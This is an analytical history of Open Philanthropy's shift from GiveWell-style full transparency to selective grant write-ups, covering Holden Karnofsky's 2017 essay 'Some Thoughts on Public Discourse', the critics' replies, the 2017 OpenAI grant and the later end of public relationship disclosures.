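# Holden Karnofsky's "Some Thoughts on Public Discourse" and Open Philanthropy's Reduced Transparency

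## From GiveWell's full transparency to selective grant write-ups, 2007 to 2016

"Some Thoughts on Public Discourse" is an essay that Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2017. It explains why he had come to see more drawbacks and fewer benefits in public discourse, by which he meant public communication aimed mainly at explaining one's thinking and finding the truth, rather than raising money or promoting a cause. The essay defended a change that had largely happened already. In September 2016, Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant, a practice that grew out of GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. Much of the later criticism came from people who follow AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, because some grant pages in that area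 were eventually only one sentence long.

### The organizations and the money

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to find outstanding charities and to publish the reasoning behind each recommendation so that donors could judge it. GiveWell is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. GiveWell's influence depends on donors choosing to follow its advice.

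Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It dates its partnership with GiveWell to an announcement in June 2012. The partnership came to centre on GiveWell Labs, a project for finding good grants beyond charities with proven records, which the partners renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014) that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the work. At that point the project was a brand with a website, and its staff worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that by then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

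Good Ventures pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. In 2016, staff investigated and recommended grants, and both Tuna and Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's head, had to approve them. Open Philanthropy therefore had to persuade only two people, whereas GiveWell had to persuade strangers to donate.

### The case for publishing everything

In December 2007, during GiveWell's first year, Karnofsky explained why it published so much in a GiveWell blog post, *Transparency, measurement, humility*. He argued that however much GiveWell learned and however hard it worked, it could always be wrong, so it should invite as many people as possible to examine its reasoning and object. He defended measuring results for the same reason, since measurement can show a charity that it is wrong. He saw "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time" in large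 foundations that kept their data and reasoning confidential, and he was sure that even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside perspectives.

Readers objected in the comments. One, signing as Caledonian, agreed that Gates could get valuable advice by inviting it, but predicted that it would come buried under fraud, ignorance, greed and well-meant bad judgment, because wealth attracts people who want some of it. Caledonian thought that sorting the good from the bad would probably not be worth the effort, so what looked like arrogance might be pragmatism. Another commenter, Jeffrey B., pointed out that Gates already had advisory boards and staff and had consulted many people.

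Karnofsky conceded that Gates had plenty of ways to hear outside views, though he still thought a foundation that rich could afford to sort through low-quality feedback and would gain from it. He also distinguished two losses from secrecy that the post had conflated: the foundation forgoes feedback, and individual donors miss out on information they could use. He wrote that both mattered but that he had overstated the importance of feedback.

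The distinction matters for what came later because the two benefits require different amounts of publishing. Readers can't criticize a particular decision without knowing the reasons for it, but they can learn a lot about how a careful funder thinks from a good sample of write-ups.

For several years the practice stayed close to the 2007 ideal, even as the work became more speculative. In *GiveWell Labs*, the plan for the new project, Karnofsky expected to rely on guesses and judgment calls, and he planned to publish those too, so that outsiders would have to take as little as possible on trust. He intended to share the sources of ideas, the full list of proposals considered, the reasons for dropping some of them, and the material collected on the finalists. The only stated exception was for confidentiality agreements.

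In *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked why such openness was rare. Karnofsky estimated that writing up took maybe half of all research time, so that in some sense the staff could learn twice as much if they felt no need to share. But he said he would still want to spend a great deal of time, maybe almost as much, on clear, supported write-ups even if no outsider could ever read them. Writing forced the staff to reopen questions they had thought settled, and new employees could learn from the old pages. These are reasons to write but not to publish, since an organization that wrote only for itself would get the same benefits.

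### What publishing cost by 2014

In September 2014, Karnofsky wrote that he was no longer puzzled by foundations' silence. In *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) described three difficulties he and his colleagues had faced.

GiveWell's brand was one reason it became hesitant to publish anything it had not thought through and worded with care. No reader checked every statement on its site, and even close readers relied on the name as a sign that the contents were sound, so a careless page could damage trust in all the others. Most public pages went through a "vet", in which a staff member who had not written the page checked whether each statement had proper support. Giving decisions were especially awkward to write up because even the simplest involved guesswork. A funder had once told Karnofsky that they kept their reasons private because the reasons fell short of academic standards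 and would not look credible.

Writing about grantees was harder. GiveWell could not report candidly on its own results without reporting on the organizations it had supported, and good organizations might stay away if working with GiveWell became risky. So even in its most open period, GiveWell showed organizations drafts in advance and sometimes negotiated over the wording for months. An organization under review could withdraw even after GiveWell had written a draft, and GiveWell would then publish only that the organization had declined to take part. GiveWell was also generally reluctant to publish a write-up that made a grantee highly uncomfortable.

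The remaining difficulty was that hardly anyone else did this. Organizations know what to send when asked for a budget, but people were surprised or wary when GiveWell brought up transparency. Some underestimated how much it intended to publish, so senior staff on both sides had to talk it through. Karnofsky believed the same openness would take far less effort if the practice were even moderately common.

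Karnofsky still judged the benefits to be greater. Drafting improved the staff's thinking, and grantees who read the drafts often corrected key points. Publishing gave information to new donors, who had very little to read about how to give well. It also made GiveWell credible. He doubted that any reader checked most of the claims, but a reader could pick one that looked unlikely and click through from the blog to a more detailed page, and from there to a footnote, until the reasoning was clear. Some readers did a lot of this spot-checking, and others relied on their word.

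Spot-checking is informative because the reader chooses what to check, which matters for the later policy. If the funder chooses which decisions to explain, a reader can still test the quality of those explanations but learns much less about the decisions left out.

The 2007 argument centred on criticism from strangers, but Karnofsky did not include this among the benefits he listed in 2014. In his closing paragraph that year, he called transparency "a costly but essential goal" and said he would seriously consider dropping the emphasis on it if he ever came to believe that doing so would do more good.

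### The policy of September 2016

Open Philanthropy never published a full account of every grant, but before September 2016 it usually published in-depth write-ups for most of them. When it wrote little about a grant, the grant's page linked to a standing explanation. Open Philanthropy explained there that skipping a long write-up could save staff time with little harm to its larger aims, and that sometimes another factor stood in the way, such as a grantee's discomfort with what Open Philanthropy would want to share. It also wanted to be able to write little in such cases without making the grant look extremely unusual.

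Karnofsky (2016) raised a more basic objection in *Hits-based giving*, published that April. He argued that a philanthropist should accept a high risk of failure, even above 90 percent, where a success would be large enough to make up for it. Such grants are hard to defend in writing, since the best of them may rest on knowledge that few people share. Karnofsky feared that staff who had to justify each grant publicly would think ahead to the write-up and avoid complicated cases. To prevent this, Open Philanthropy had begun having staff recommend grants in internal documents, which other people later "translated" for the public.

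The formal change came on 16 September with *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016), which began by distinguishing two ideas that Karnofsky thought the organization had confused. One was that philanthropists should share what they learn. The other was near-comprehensive transparency, under which they publish enough for outsiders to understand and criticize the reasoning behind every decision. Near-comprehensive transparency suited GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public and offers its openness as a reason to follow them. Open Philanthropy's mission was to give as effectively as it could and to share its findings so that others could build on them. Karnofsky argued that this only required publishing much more than other funders did, without trying to explain everything.

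He then gave three reasons why the balance of costs and benefits had shifted.

The first was complexity. GiveWell looked for charities whose case it could make from public, checkable information. Open Philanthropy had dropped that requirement so it could consider riskier grants, and it had hired specialists whose judgment drew on years of experience and private contacts. The gap between why the staff believed something and what they could efficiently explain was growing quickly. Karnofsky gave the example of two blog posts he had written earlier that year arguing that AI risk was an outstanding cause for a philanthropist. They took more than 70 hours of his time, plus time from many other people, but gave only a broad outline.

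The posts themselves support his account. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He defined the term as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He told readers he did not expect to convince them, because the estimate depended on many undocumented conversations. For technical advice he relied most on three researchers who were also close friends. The crucial point was how many problems remained to be solved in AI research and how hard they were, and an outsider who wanted to reach the same view on it would have to build similar relationships of trust or become an expert. The companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reported 25 further conversations with AI researchers, including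 some whom staff had sought out as likely critics. Those conversations were in confidence, so Karnofsky could summarize them only in general terms, however long he spent writing.

Karnofsky thought the complexity of Open Philanthropy's work made public discourse less useful as well as more difficult. Because Open Philanthropy could not make its full case to a general audience, that audience offered few helpful criticisms, and the staff relied on the communities that knew the subject best for most critical feedback. This is a milder form of Caledonian's point about the flood of bad advice. It is plausible, but readers who receive only an outline can criticize only the outline, so their comments were poor partly because they had so little to work with. Relying on specialist communities also has a drawback when the specialists are few and know the funder socially. Karnofsky was aware of this,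 and he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations in the companion post on AI.

The second reason was controversy. In policy work, a detailed account of a grantee's plans could help its opponents anticipate them. In some fields, staff risked harassment. In others, the public might widely misread Open Philanthropy's thinking, which could hurt its standing as an employer, funder or partner and make the best-informed people less willing to give it feedback. Karnofsky again gave the example of AI risk. Working on it meant that some people would see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and hostile to technology, while others would see it as obsessed with technology and overconfident. He reported no actual damage from the AI posts and thought the organization had largely managed these risks so far, though this had taken significant time and care over its public communications.

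The third reason was a change in how write-ups were produced. Program officers, the staff in charge of a field, used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it publicly. Under the new process, they wrote only the internal document, and other staff produced the public version. This saved program officers time and made the operation more efficient overall, but each public write-up now took extra work and no longer helped staff think or keep track. Karnofsky had prized that benefit in 2013, but it now came from internal documents that outsiders did not see. Because Open Philanthropy had chosen this process, it was partly responsible for the extra work of publishing.

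The list of reasons does not include growth, although Open Philanthropy was growing quickly. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reported that it recommended over $100 million of grants in 2016, up from under $20 million the year before. About $11 million of the 2016 total went to AI risk. Nine years later the organization, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, gave growth as the explanation. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director recalled the early openness and wrote that it "didn't scale well".

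### What stopped and what continued

Karnofsky presented the change as mainly conceptual and called the immediate steps "relatively minor". Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant. It also used the word "transparency" less, because it sounded too much like a promise of completeness, and favoured "openness" and "information sharing" instead.

Open Philanthropy would still write at length about many grants, choosing those that best represented its thinking or seemed interesting for some other reason. Most other grants would appear in its public database with the date, amount, recipient and a link to a page on the relevant field. It would also keep publishing its reasons for choosing each field, annual reviews, posts about major changes of mind, and notes from some conversations with experts, though program officers tended not to publish notes of talks with their close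 contacts. Staff could share further information privately with particular people they trusted to keep it confidential.

Karnofsky argued that this would preserve essentially all of the benefit he now valued most, which was letting others see the big picture and decide whether Open Philanthropy's style of reasoning appealed to them. He was probably right about that, but readers who wanted to examine a particular grant were worse off. Grant pages with little detail had been exceptions that linked to an explanation, but from September 2016 they were ordinary.

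In some cases Open Philanthropy would hold back even the date, amount and recipient. Karnofsky gave three reasons: these basic facts might reveal tactics on a contested issue to opponents, expose the organization to harassment, or carry a serious risk of misinterpretation where the reasoning would be slow and difficult to explain. Staff would then generally delay publication until they had settled on a good way to communicate about the grant, with no fixed time limit. Karnofsky expected such cases to be rare and did not say that AI grants would be among them, but the third reason combined the problems of complexity and reputation, which he had just illustrated with AI risk. He added in a footnote that the database excluded some grants on which the staff advised Good Ventures.

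## What Karnofsky argued in February 2017, and the replies

In early 2017, effective altruists were arguing publicly about honesty and how organizations should treat their critics. One dispute began with a forum post about the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least 10 percent of one's income. Ben Todd, then head of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, commented that it made sense for critics to show a post to the organization concerned before publishing it, since the organization might already have dealt with the issue. On 11 January, Sarah Constantin quoted Todd and others in a blog post called "EA Has A Lying Problem" and argued that the movement did not value honesty enough. Nathan Young (2022), who shared the post again, recalled that it had consumed discussion in the movement at the time.

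In a follow-up post, Constantin admitted that none of the statements she had quoted were lies and that she had exaggerated Todd's position. Todd had explained that he wanted critics to check their facts, not ask permission, because false but memorable criticism had destroyed organizations. She still opposed his advice, arguing that what people had said in public was already on the record and that checking with them made extra work for both sides. She argued that checking would also favour critics on friendly terms with the organizations, much as reporters who rely on good relations with the White House tend to produce biased stories.

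Ben Hoffman, a friend of Constantin's, had a different objection in *Between honesty and perjury* (2017). He thought showing drafts was good practice and did it himself, but he argued that asking only critics to do it in effect penalized criticism. Readers would then hear too little from critics, and could trust what they heard only if organizations were unusually forthcoming about the evidence against themselves.

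Karnofsky posted *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* on 23 February 2017, after Hoffman and several colleagues had reviewed a draft. He wrote that recent disagreements about public discussion, some of them over Open Philanthropy's own approach, had prompted the post, but he did not say which ones.

### How useful strangers' comments had been

Karnofsky attributed his 2007 attack on secretive foundations partly to his belief that useful knowledge is spread so widely that nobody can predict who will have it. He had therefore wanted funders to invite objections from everyone.

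After nearly a decade of publishing, Karnofsky was "hard-pressed" to think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed the staff's views. The staff did receive important criticism and change their views, but most of the valuable criticism came from a small number of people who followed the work closely and usually had some relationship with the staff. Other people's comments often made reasonable points the staff already knew, and the rest seemed unreasonable or were hard to understand. He compared this to academia, where outsiders' arguments seldom change specialists' minds, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes not.

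This is one person's recollection, and he gave no tally. It still deserves some weight, because Karnofsky had spent years working from the opposite assumption. But it doesn't establish whether the strangers were wrong. Karnofsky acknowledged that outside critics may often have been right and that the staff may have failed to learn from them.

His test was also narrow, since it counted only comments that taught the staff something new. Public criticism can push an organization to act on what it already knows, as happened with Animal Charity Evaluators, one of Constantin's targets. One of its pages could make readers think there was strong evidence for handing out leaflets about farm animals. According to Hoffman, critics had pointed this out publicly several times, and staff had repeatedly said they understood and were revising the page. The organization did not add a prominent disclaimer,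 take down a calculator that estimated how many animals a donation would spare, or update its list of mistakes until after Constantin's post. It announced these changes in the comments on *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, a reply to Constantin by a forum user called Raemon. Constantin's post would fail Karnofsky's test, because the organization already knew about the problem.

Another comment in that thread suggests why public criticism might look poorer than it could be. The commenter had several criticisms of effective altruism but was unlikely to publish them, because a version that wouldn't do them too much social harm would either be heavily watered down or take too long to write. Someone else replied that the same was true of at least a dozen people. The first commenter did not think the movement was worse than most in this respect, and expected a carefully written critique to earn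 praise. Still, if informed people tend to keep quiet in public, a funder will find public comments disappointing no matter how much its readers know.

Two commenters on *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* objected to how Karnofsky separated strangers from insiders. One, whom Karnofsky addressed as John, suggested that publishing works as an advertisement, because some of the people who see it become well informed, and some of those then form relationships with the staff. The other, Michael, added that blog readers who start writing privately no longer count as part of the public, so public discourse looks useless almost by definition.

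Suppose an organization has 10,000 readers, of whom 20 become private correspondents. In one year it receives 50 useful criticisms, 48 from the correspondents and 2 from comments on its blog. Counted by channel, public writing produced only 4 percent of the criticisms. But if all 20 correspondents first got in touch because of something it had published, the organization would have received none of the 50 without its public writing.

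Karnofsky could accept this and still publish less. Suppose the organization put out 100 pages that year, and the ten most general ones attracted all 20 correspondents. It could have dropped the other 90 pages without losing a single correspondent. His actual reply to Michael was similar. He agreed that publishing had sometimes brought in good critics, but he thought this justified sharing enough to interest potentially helpful people, not explaining everything or answering every criticism.

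The important number, then, is how many good critics the detailed pages attract that the general ones would not, and neither side had figures for it. The detailed pages may attract more such critics than their readership suggests, since a person who finishes a long grant write-up is the kind of person who might become a well-informed critic.

John also thought Open Philanthropy could get better comments if it made clear that it wanted them. His example was Y Combinator, a start-up investor that promises to read every application. He suggested that ordinary investment firms get poor applications through their websites partly because applicants assume nobody takes their submissions seriously. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy had already published lists of open questions, asked for ideas and thanked people for their input. Conversations with sharp outsiders had helped him see which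 of his premises were most controversial. But he thought it unrealistic to expect many new considerations from people without a great deal of context, including his earlier self, who had worked in finance. He conceded that a large and creative effort might produce much better feedback, though he had no promising ideas for one.

Vipul Naik, who maintained public lists of donations and had recently quoted Karnofsky's 2007 post, wrote the longest reply. He argued that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had tried only one kind of transparency. Software projects on the website GitHub, for example, automatically show every change to their code, and other organizations commit to a plan in advance or publish data that outsiders can easily analyse. Naik saw little of this at GiveWell and thought its experience could not support broad claims about openness. Karnofsky agreed with the substance and said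 he had described only his own experience. The essay is therefore weak evidence about what other funders would gain from publishing.

Naik also complained of "seas of generality" in Karnofsky's recent writing, and suspected that Karnofsky was being vague to make his writing hard to dispute. Naik counted comments to show that readers wanted specifics. Four posts he considered vague, including the September 2016 post on openness, had drawn 1, 1, 6 and 8 comments, while four specific ones had drawn 17, 14, 27 and 7. Of the specific posts, two were about treating intestinal worms, one was about campaigns against cages for hens, and one was about how population ethics affects the value of preventing malaria deaths.

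Another commenter objected that comment counts are a poor measure of a post's value, because flawed or controversial posts attract comments while solid, well-argued ones often get few. Naik had also chosen the eight posts himself, and he acknowledged that Karnofsky was not trying to maximize engagement. The averages of 4 and about 16 therefore show little except that specific posts can start a discussion.

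Karnofsky denied that he was trying to be hard to criticize. He conceded that the posts were imprecise, but said that they summarized views with many premises, some of them hard to put into words. He said the posts were meant to help readers find where they disagreed.

### The costs of publishing

Karnofsky also believed early on that foundations risk little by publishing because they do not answer to the public. He attributed their silence to fear of embarrassment, or to habits borrowed from companies and government agencies, which have more to lose.

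In 2016 Karnofsky worried about Open Philanthropy's reputation and its relationships with the best-informed critics. By 2017 he also worried that many people look for chances to quote others in bad faith, and that many readers never correct the first impression such quotes leave. So everything he published needed more care, and he had less time for it.

Naik pointed out that Karnofsky gave no example of actual harm. He thought the main obstacle was the time writing takes, and that a writer who can't explain an idea clearly should not blame hostile readers. He also accused Karnofsky of making public discourse look worse for reputation than it was by defining it to leave out benefits such as fundraising.

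Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had "incurred few costs from public discourse" but was trying to avoid risks it perceived. He said his definition concerned the purpose of a piece of writing and did not exclude benefits that followed from it. He believed Open Philanthropy's public writing had helped its reputation overall, but he expected less careful writing to do harm.

This reply makes the argument clearer and more modest. For the kind of writing Open Philanthropy published, the main drawback was the staff time needed to keep it from causing harm. But the lack of harm may mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was smaller than Karnofsky thought, and he offered no evidence to distinguish the two.

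Karnofsky himself raised a less flattering explanation for his change of mind. He and his colleagues might have valued openness when they were outsiders desperate for information, and less once they were insiders who could usually get it. He accepted that this was partly true but thought the other factors mattered more. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the relationships that gave the staff private information also gave them their best criticism. He also noted that useful surprises from the public had been especially rare in recent years, which fits either explanation.

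One commenter argued more generally that people often become less willing to change course as they age and gain influence, and that they explain this in so many different ways that any particular explanation deserves suspicion. The commenter warned that protecting existing influence leads to slow hardening, and called Karnofsky's list of principles a potential "straightjacket". Karnofsky agreed that his stated reasons were only his best guess and that there was a significant risk of his views hardening, but he thought public discourse did little to prevent it.

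The commenter accepted that last point and did not object to answering critics selectively, but wanted space for half-formed and even absurd ideas. Karnofsky said that private conversations were better for this while public mistakes remained so risky. The commenter doubted that people who are cautious in public are usually much bolder in private, and readers could not check whether Open Philanthropy's staff were an exception.

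### Why he still published

Karnofsky said he was glad that Open Philanthropy still published a lot for a funder. He said its writing attracted people who shared its values, some of whom later became informed critics. Writing also still clarified his thinking, and readers' reactions showed him which parts were most controversial, which led to better feedback from people who knew the subject. He remembered his frustration at not being able to learn how important institutions thought, and he wondered how the next generation of critics would develop if all the substantive conversations took place offline.

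Except for this last concern, these are mostly benefits to Open Philanthropy. The highest-rated comment on the essay objected to that emphasis, arguing that as an organization becomes more expert, it gains less from publishing but its readers gain more. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy's work had saved months of duplicated research. A third always started with Open Philanthropy's conversation notes and short reviews when looking into a new field, and warned that sharing information through personal networks would exclude competent people who did not know the right contacts.

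Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy still strongly preferred to publish useful material where it saw no significant drawbacks, and that the most helpful content was generally not the riskiest. The comments partly support him, because these readers mainly praised research on whole fields, which the 2016 policy had kept.

But grant write-ups can be valuable too. Another commenter had received a different foundation's write-ups privately, found them "a treasure trove of useful information" and asked to post them. The foundation refused for reasons much like Karnofsky's, and shared them only with a select group of like-minded funders.

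### Rules for answering critics and showing drafts

Karnofsky explained in the essay that he generally wrote publicly only to set out basic ideas he expected to link to often, to address a concern that mattered to someone whose relationship he valued, or to answer a question someone had asked him directly. He always had at least one other person read the text first. He tried to understand the premises behind people's important decisions, and he avoided judging anyone's character or rationality from their public statements.

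Anyone who asked a direct question on Open Philanthropy's blog would get an answer, and Karnofsky felt that he also owed a response to people who emailed or came to its events. He did not feel the same obligation when people mentioned Open Philanthropy on Facebook or in a forum comment. He usually addressed specific claims that were crucial to an argument against its actions, and often ignored vague or tangential ones. He judged long critiques by their summaries and felt no duty to read more than five pages of something just because it was about Open Philanthropy. He generally answered a question if someone whose relationship he valued told him it was worth his time.

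He also thought critics gave too much weight to small inconsistencies as evidence of an organization's values or standards of reasoning. Leaders constantly settle for imperfect answers to save time, so he wanted critics to focus on important decisions that the organization could have made better in some specific way. A month earlier, Hoffman had argued nearly the opposite. He said that outsiders can't verify most of what an organization does, so they have to judge its honesty from the conduct they can see, and should trust it less after catching it withholding information, even if it then corrects that case. Karnofsky's rule works best when outsiders know enough about the important decisions to assess them. When a funder explains less about those decisions, its critics have to rely more on the kind of evidence Hoffman described.

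Karnofsky's firmest rule was to show drafts to the people he named or whose views he addressed, or at least a sample of them, unless they were outright adversaries. He told them when he planned to publish and made clear that they had no editorial control. He would correct errors, accept a reasonable delay and sometimes make a minor change to preserve a relationship, but he would not write anything he thought untrue or unfair. Sharing drafts improved accuracy and protected relationships, so he found that criticizing people had fewer downsides for him, and he saw "essentially no case against this practice".

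One commenter disputed that last claim. The commenter wrote that showing drafts takes effort, which makes people less likely to criticize or even to consider it. The practice might suit Karnofsky, who took great care over his writing anyway, but it was still a burden for people who were not public figures. Karnofsky's account also leaves out the difference in power between funders and grantees. A grantee who wants to criticize a funder may have a lot to lose, while a funder who shows a draft to a grantee has little to fear from the reply.

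In *Run Posts By Orgs*, Jeff Kaufman (2023) proposed that effective altruists normally give organizations about a week to review a critical draft. An organization that gets no warning must either drop other work to respond or reply later, when many readers will have moved on. Like Karnofsky, Kaufman did not want organizations to control the text. He conceded that the community would lose a few good posts because of the delay, since some people, himself included, find it much easier to write when they can publish immediately.

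Several people thought the losses would be greater. On LessWrong, a related forum, a commenter from Lightcone, the organization that runs the site, argued that some critics fear retaliation and are afraid to say so, and that requiring them to contact an organization first would discourage some of the most important criticism. Kaufman then added exceptions for critics who expected bad behaviour or wanted no further contact. Under the *Run Posts By Orgs* post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter said that the practice works well when organizations cooperate but badly when they become defensive, and that organizations should first show how they respond. *Productive criticism* (2023), a forum guide that also favoured a week or two of notice, warned that long delays could amount to silent vetoes.

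Elizabeth, a forum user who was wary of the practice, tried it with a post that mentioned many people and organizations. She sent 14 requests for comment, one of them an open call, and had 10 replies by the start of the next day. This suggests the wait can be short, though she thought the replies came faster than usual. Her test does not measure the larger problem that critics of the practice had described, which is that some people decide not to write at all.

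## The OpenAI grant and the end of public relationship disclosures

In March 2017, about a month after Karnofsky posted his essay, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit AI research laboratory. The grant was much larger than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to other groups working on AI risk. Under the 2016 policy, Open Philanthropy could have only listed the grant in its database, but it published a long page about it, largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure.

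### What the grant page disclosed

OpenAI was to receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it chose. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected that the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership.

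Open Philanthropy wanted to be close enough to influence one of the few companies or laboratories outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, had top researchers and were advancing the field. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Such an organization could give safety researchers a good place to work, make their subject more respectable and shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed near. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and analysis of future policy problems.

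Open Philanthropy was candid about some of the details. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded by proposing the larger arrangement. It had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought could turn out to be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secure. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but would not be surprised if new ones arose.

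Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult", but it gave some partial reasons. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Plans for events more than ten years away were unreliable, so a close relationship that let Open Philanthropy respond to many situations seemed better than funding one line of research. OpenAI also had other funders and would not depend on this grant. These reasons explain why Open Philanthropy would pay a lot for the partnership, but not why it settled on $30 million, since it gave no estimate of how much influence a board seat would bring or what else the money could have achieved.

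The page ended with a disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also listed Karnofsky's engagement to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The disclosure is unusually frank, but it omits how Open Philanthropy dealt with the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisors' views when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two best candidates, and it did not specify whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisors it consulted. It also did not name the grant's investigator or describe any independent review.

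### Hoffman's argument about trust

The best-known criticism came in April 2017 from Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. Hoffman, who had once worked for GiveWell, described public trust as a kind of loan. GiveWell had earned trust by evaluating charities in ways readers could check. Open Philanthropy then drew on that reputation in areas where outsiders could check much less. Now it was buying influence over OpenAI, which in his view implied that it had better judgment than the people already running the laboratory. He saw no record of results to support that claim, only a growing amount of money and attention from people who already trusted the organization.

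Hoffman compared this to a three-year-old covering her own reward chart with stickers, and to a confidence game, in which the trust people have already given becomes the argument for trusting more. He added that not all confidence games are bad and offered a less loaded description, a venture that depends on increasing leverage. Still, one LessWrong reader thought the long opening about Ponzi schemes made the essay sound more hostile than Hoffman probably intended.

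Hoffman's account of GiveWell was less favourable than the word "earned" suggests. GiveWell checked whether charities carried out their programmes, but according to Hoffman it had not later tested whether the benefits it predicted had occurred. One of his examples was VillageReach, a charity that supported immunization in Mozambique and received over $2 million because of GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell later doubted its original estimate of the charity's impact but still counted the money in its own impact figures.

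In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, a former VillageReach donor pointed to a March 2012 GiveWell blog post that had made the change of view fairly easy to notice. Hoffman conceded that regular readers had a good chance of seeing it, but wished it had been easier to find later. Another commenter argued that people could reasonably trust GiveWell because they had read its analysis and found it good. Hoffman replied in 2019 that few people seemed to have done this, since those he talked to were often surprised by what GiveWell had never checked.

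The commenter still has a point, because careful public analysis is hard to fake and is evidence of skill even before anyone measures the results. But skill at comparing charities is only weak evidence that someone will be effective on the board of an AI laboratory.

In response to Hoffman's point about trust, one commenter noted that nearly all the money came from Good Ventures, which could question Open Philanthropy's staff directly. The commenter compared Good Ventures to a diner who first visits a restaurant because of its reputation and returns because the food was good. Hoffman replied that a diner knows whether the meal was good, while a donor may never learn that a recommendation was wrong. He added that, as far as he knew, Good Ventures' only dedicated employee was its president, Cari Tuna, so it relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's staff.

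Hoffman's argument applies better to ordinary donors, who did not have Tuna's access. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, had just launched EA Funds, which let donors have expert managers decide where their money went. All the managers worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Hoffman was mainly warning these donors against giving the same small group more responsibility before seeing results.

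The claim about superior judgment is the weakest part of the argument. A LessWrong commenter objected that someone can want a board seat because they have a distinct and useful view, even if they know less than the managers. Hoffman called this "a decent alternative hypothesis". The grant page partly supports it, because Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to be productive due to the two organizations' different starting assumptions. But Open Philanthropy also expected Karnofsky to oversee safety work and perhaps to help make OpenAI a positive force. That requires some confidence that his influence would improve OpenAI's decisions, though not that he could run the laboratory better than its leaders.

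Hoffman asked why, in that case, the seat should go to Karnofsky and not to someone who had worked on AI safety longer. A reader asked Karnofsky a similar question on Open Philanthropy's blog. Karnofsky answered that they had considered people from outside the organization, but he declined to explain the final choice. He said he was consulting heavily with other AI safety specialists about his goals for the partnership.

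Hoffman wasn't sure that the grant was a bad idea. He admitted that insiders might know things he did not, and that these might be difficult to convey. Karnofsky's own defence of publishing less is similar, but it doesn't refute Hoffman's conclusion, because private knowledge can give Karnofsky a good reason to make a grant without giving a stranger any reason to trust him more.

The advice to wait for results is hard to follow here, however. One LessWrong commenter compared Open Philanthropy to a hedge fund, which can keep its methods secret because investors can measure its returns. Nobody has a comparable measure for reducing AI risk, so the commenter thought that a grant as large as the one to OpenAI called for great confidence in Open Philanthropy's thinking, most of which was private. If outsiders can't check the results, they have little besides the reasoning to judge by. The complexity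 of AI grants therefore made explanations more valuable to outsiders, though it also made them more work to write.

The family connection was a secondary objection for Hoffman, who wrote that it would not have worried him if the grant had been obviously good, but that it did worry him without a clear and specific case. He could raise the connection because Open Philanthropy had published it. On the grant page he also found the board seat, the emphasis on influence over money, and a footnote explaining why Open Philanthropy usually avoided becoming a grantee's dominant funder. He used the footnote to argue that Open Philanthropy was being inconsistent. A database entry with only the date, amount and recipient would have left him far less to criticize.

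### The change in August 2017

Four months later, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Vipul Naik, who had written one of the longest replies to Karnofsky's essay, was discussing the change on Facebook by 30 August, according to his own list of his writings.

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for ending public disclosures. The organization's view of which information was important to share had changed, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The policy also defends funding people whom staff know. Many grant investigators have strong connections in their fields, and Open Philanthropy believed it would miss some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every grant with a personal connection.

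The privacy concern is serious. On the OpenAI grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed who lived with whom and who was engaged to whom, and an employee of a small grantee might reasonably object to such a notice. But this is an argument for publishing less detail. Open Philanthropy could have said that an investigator had a close personal tie to a grantee and that someone independent had reviewed the grant, without naming anyone or describing the relationship. The other reason is hard to assess because Open Philanthropy did not explain why it changed its mind.

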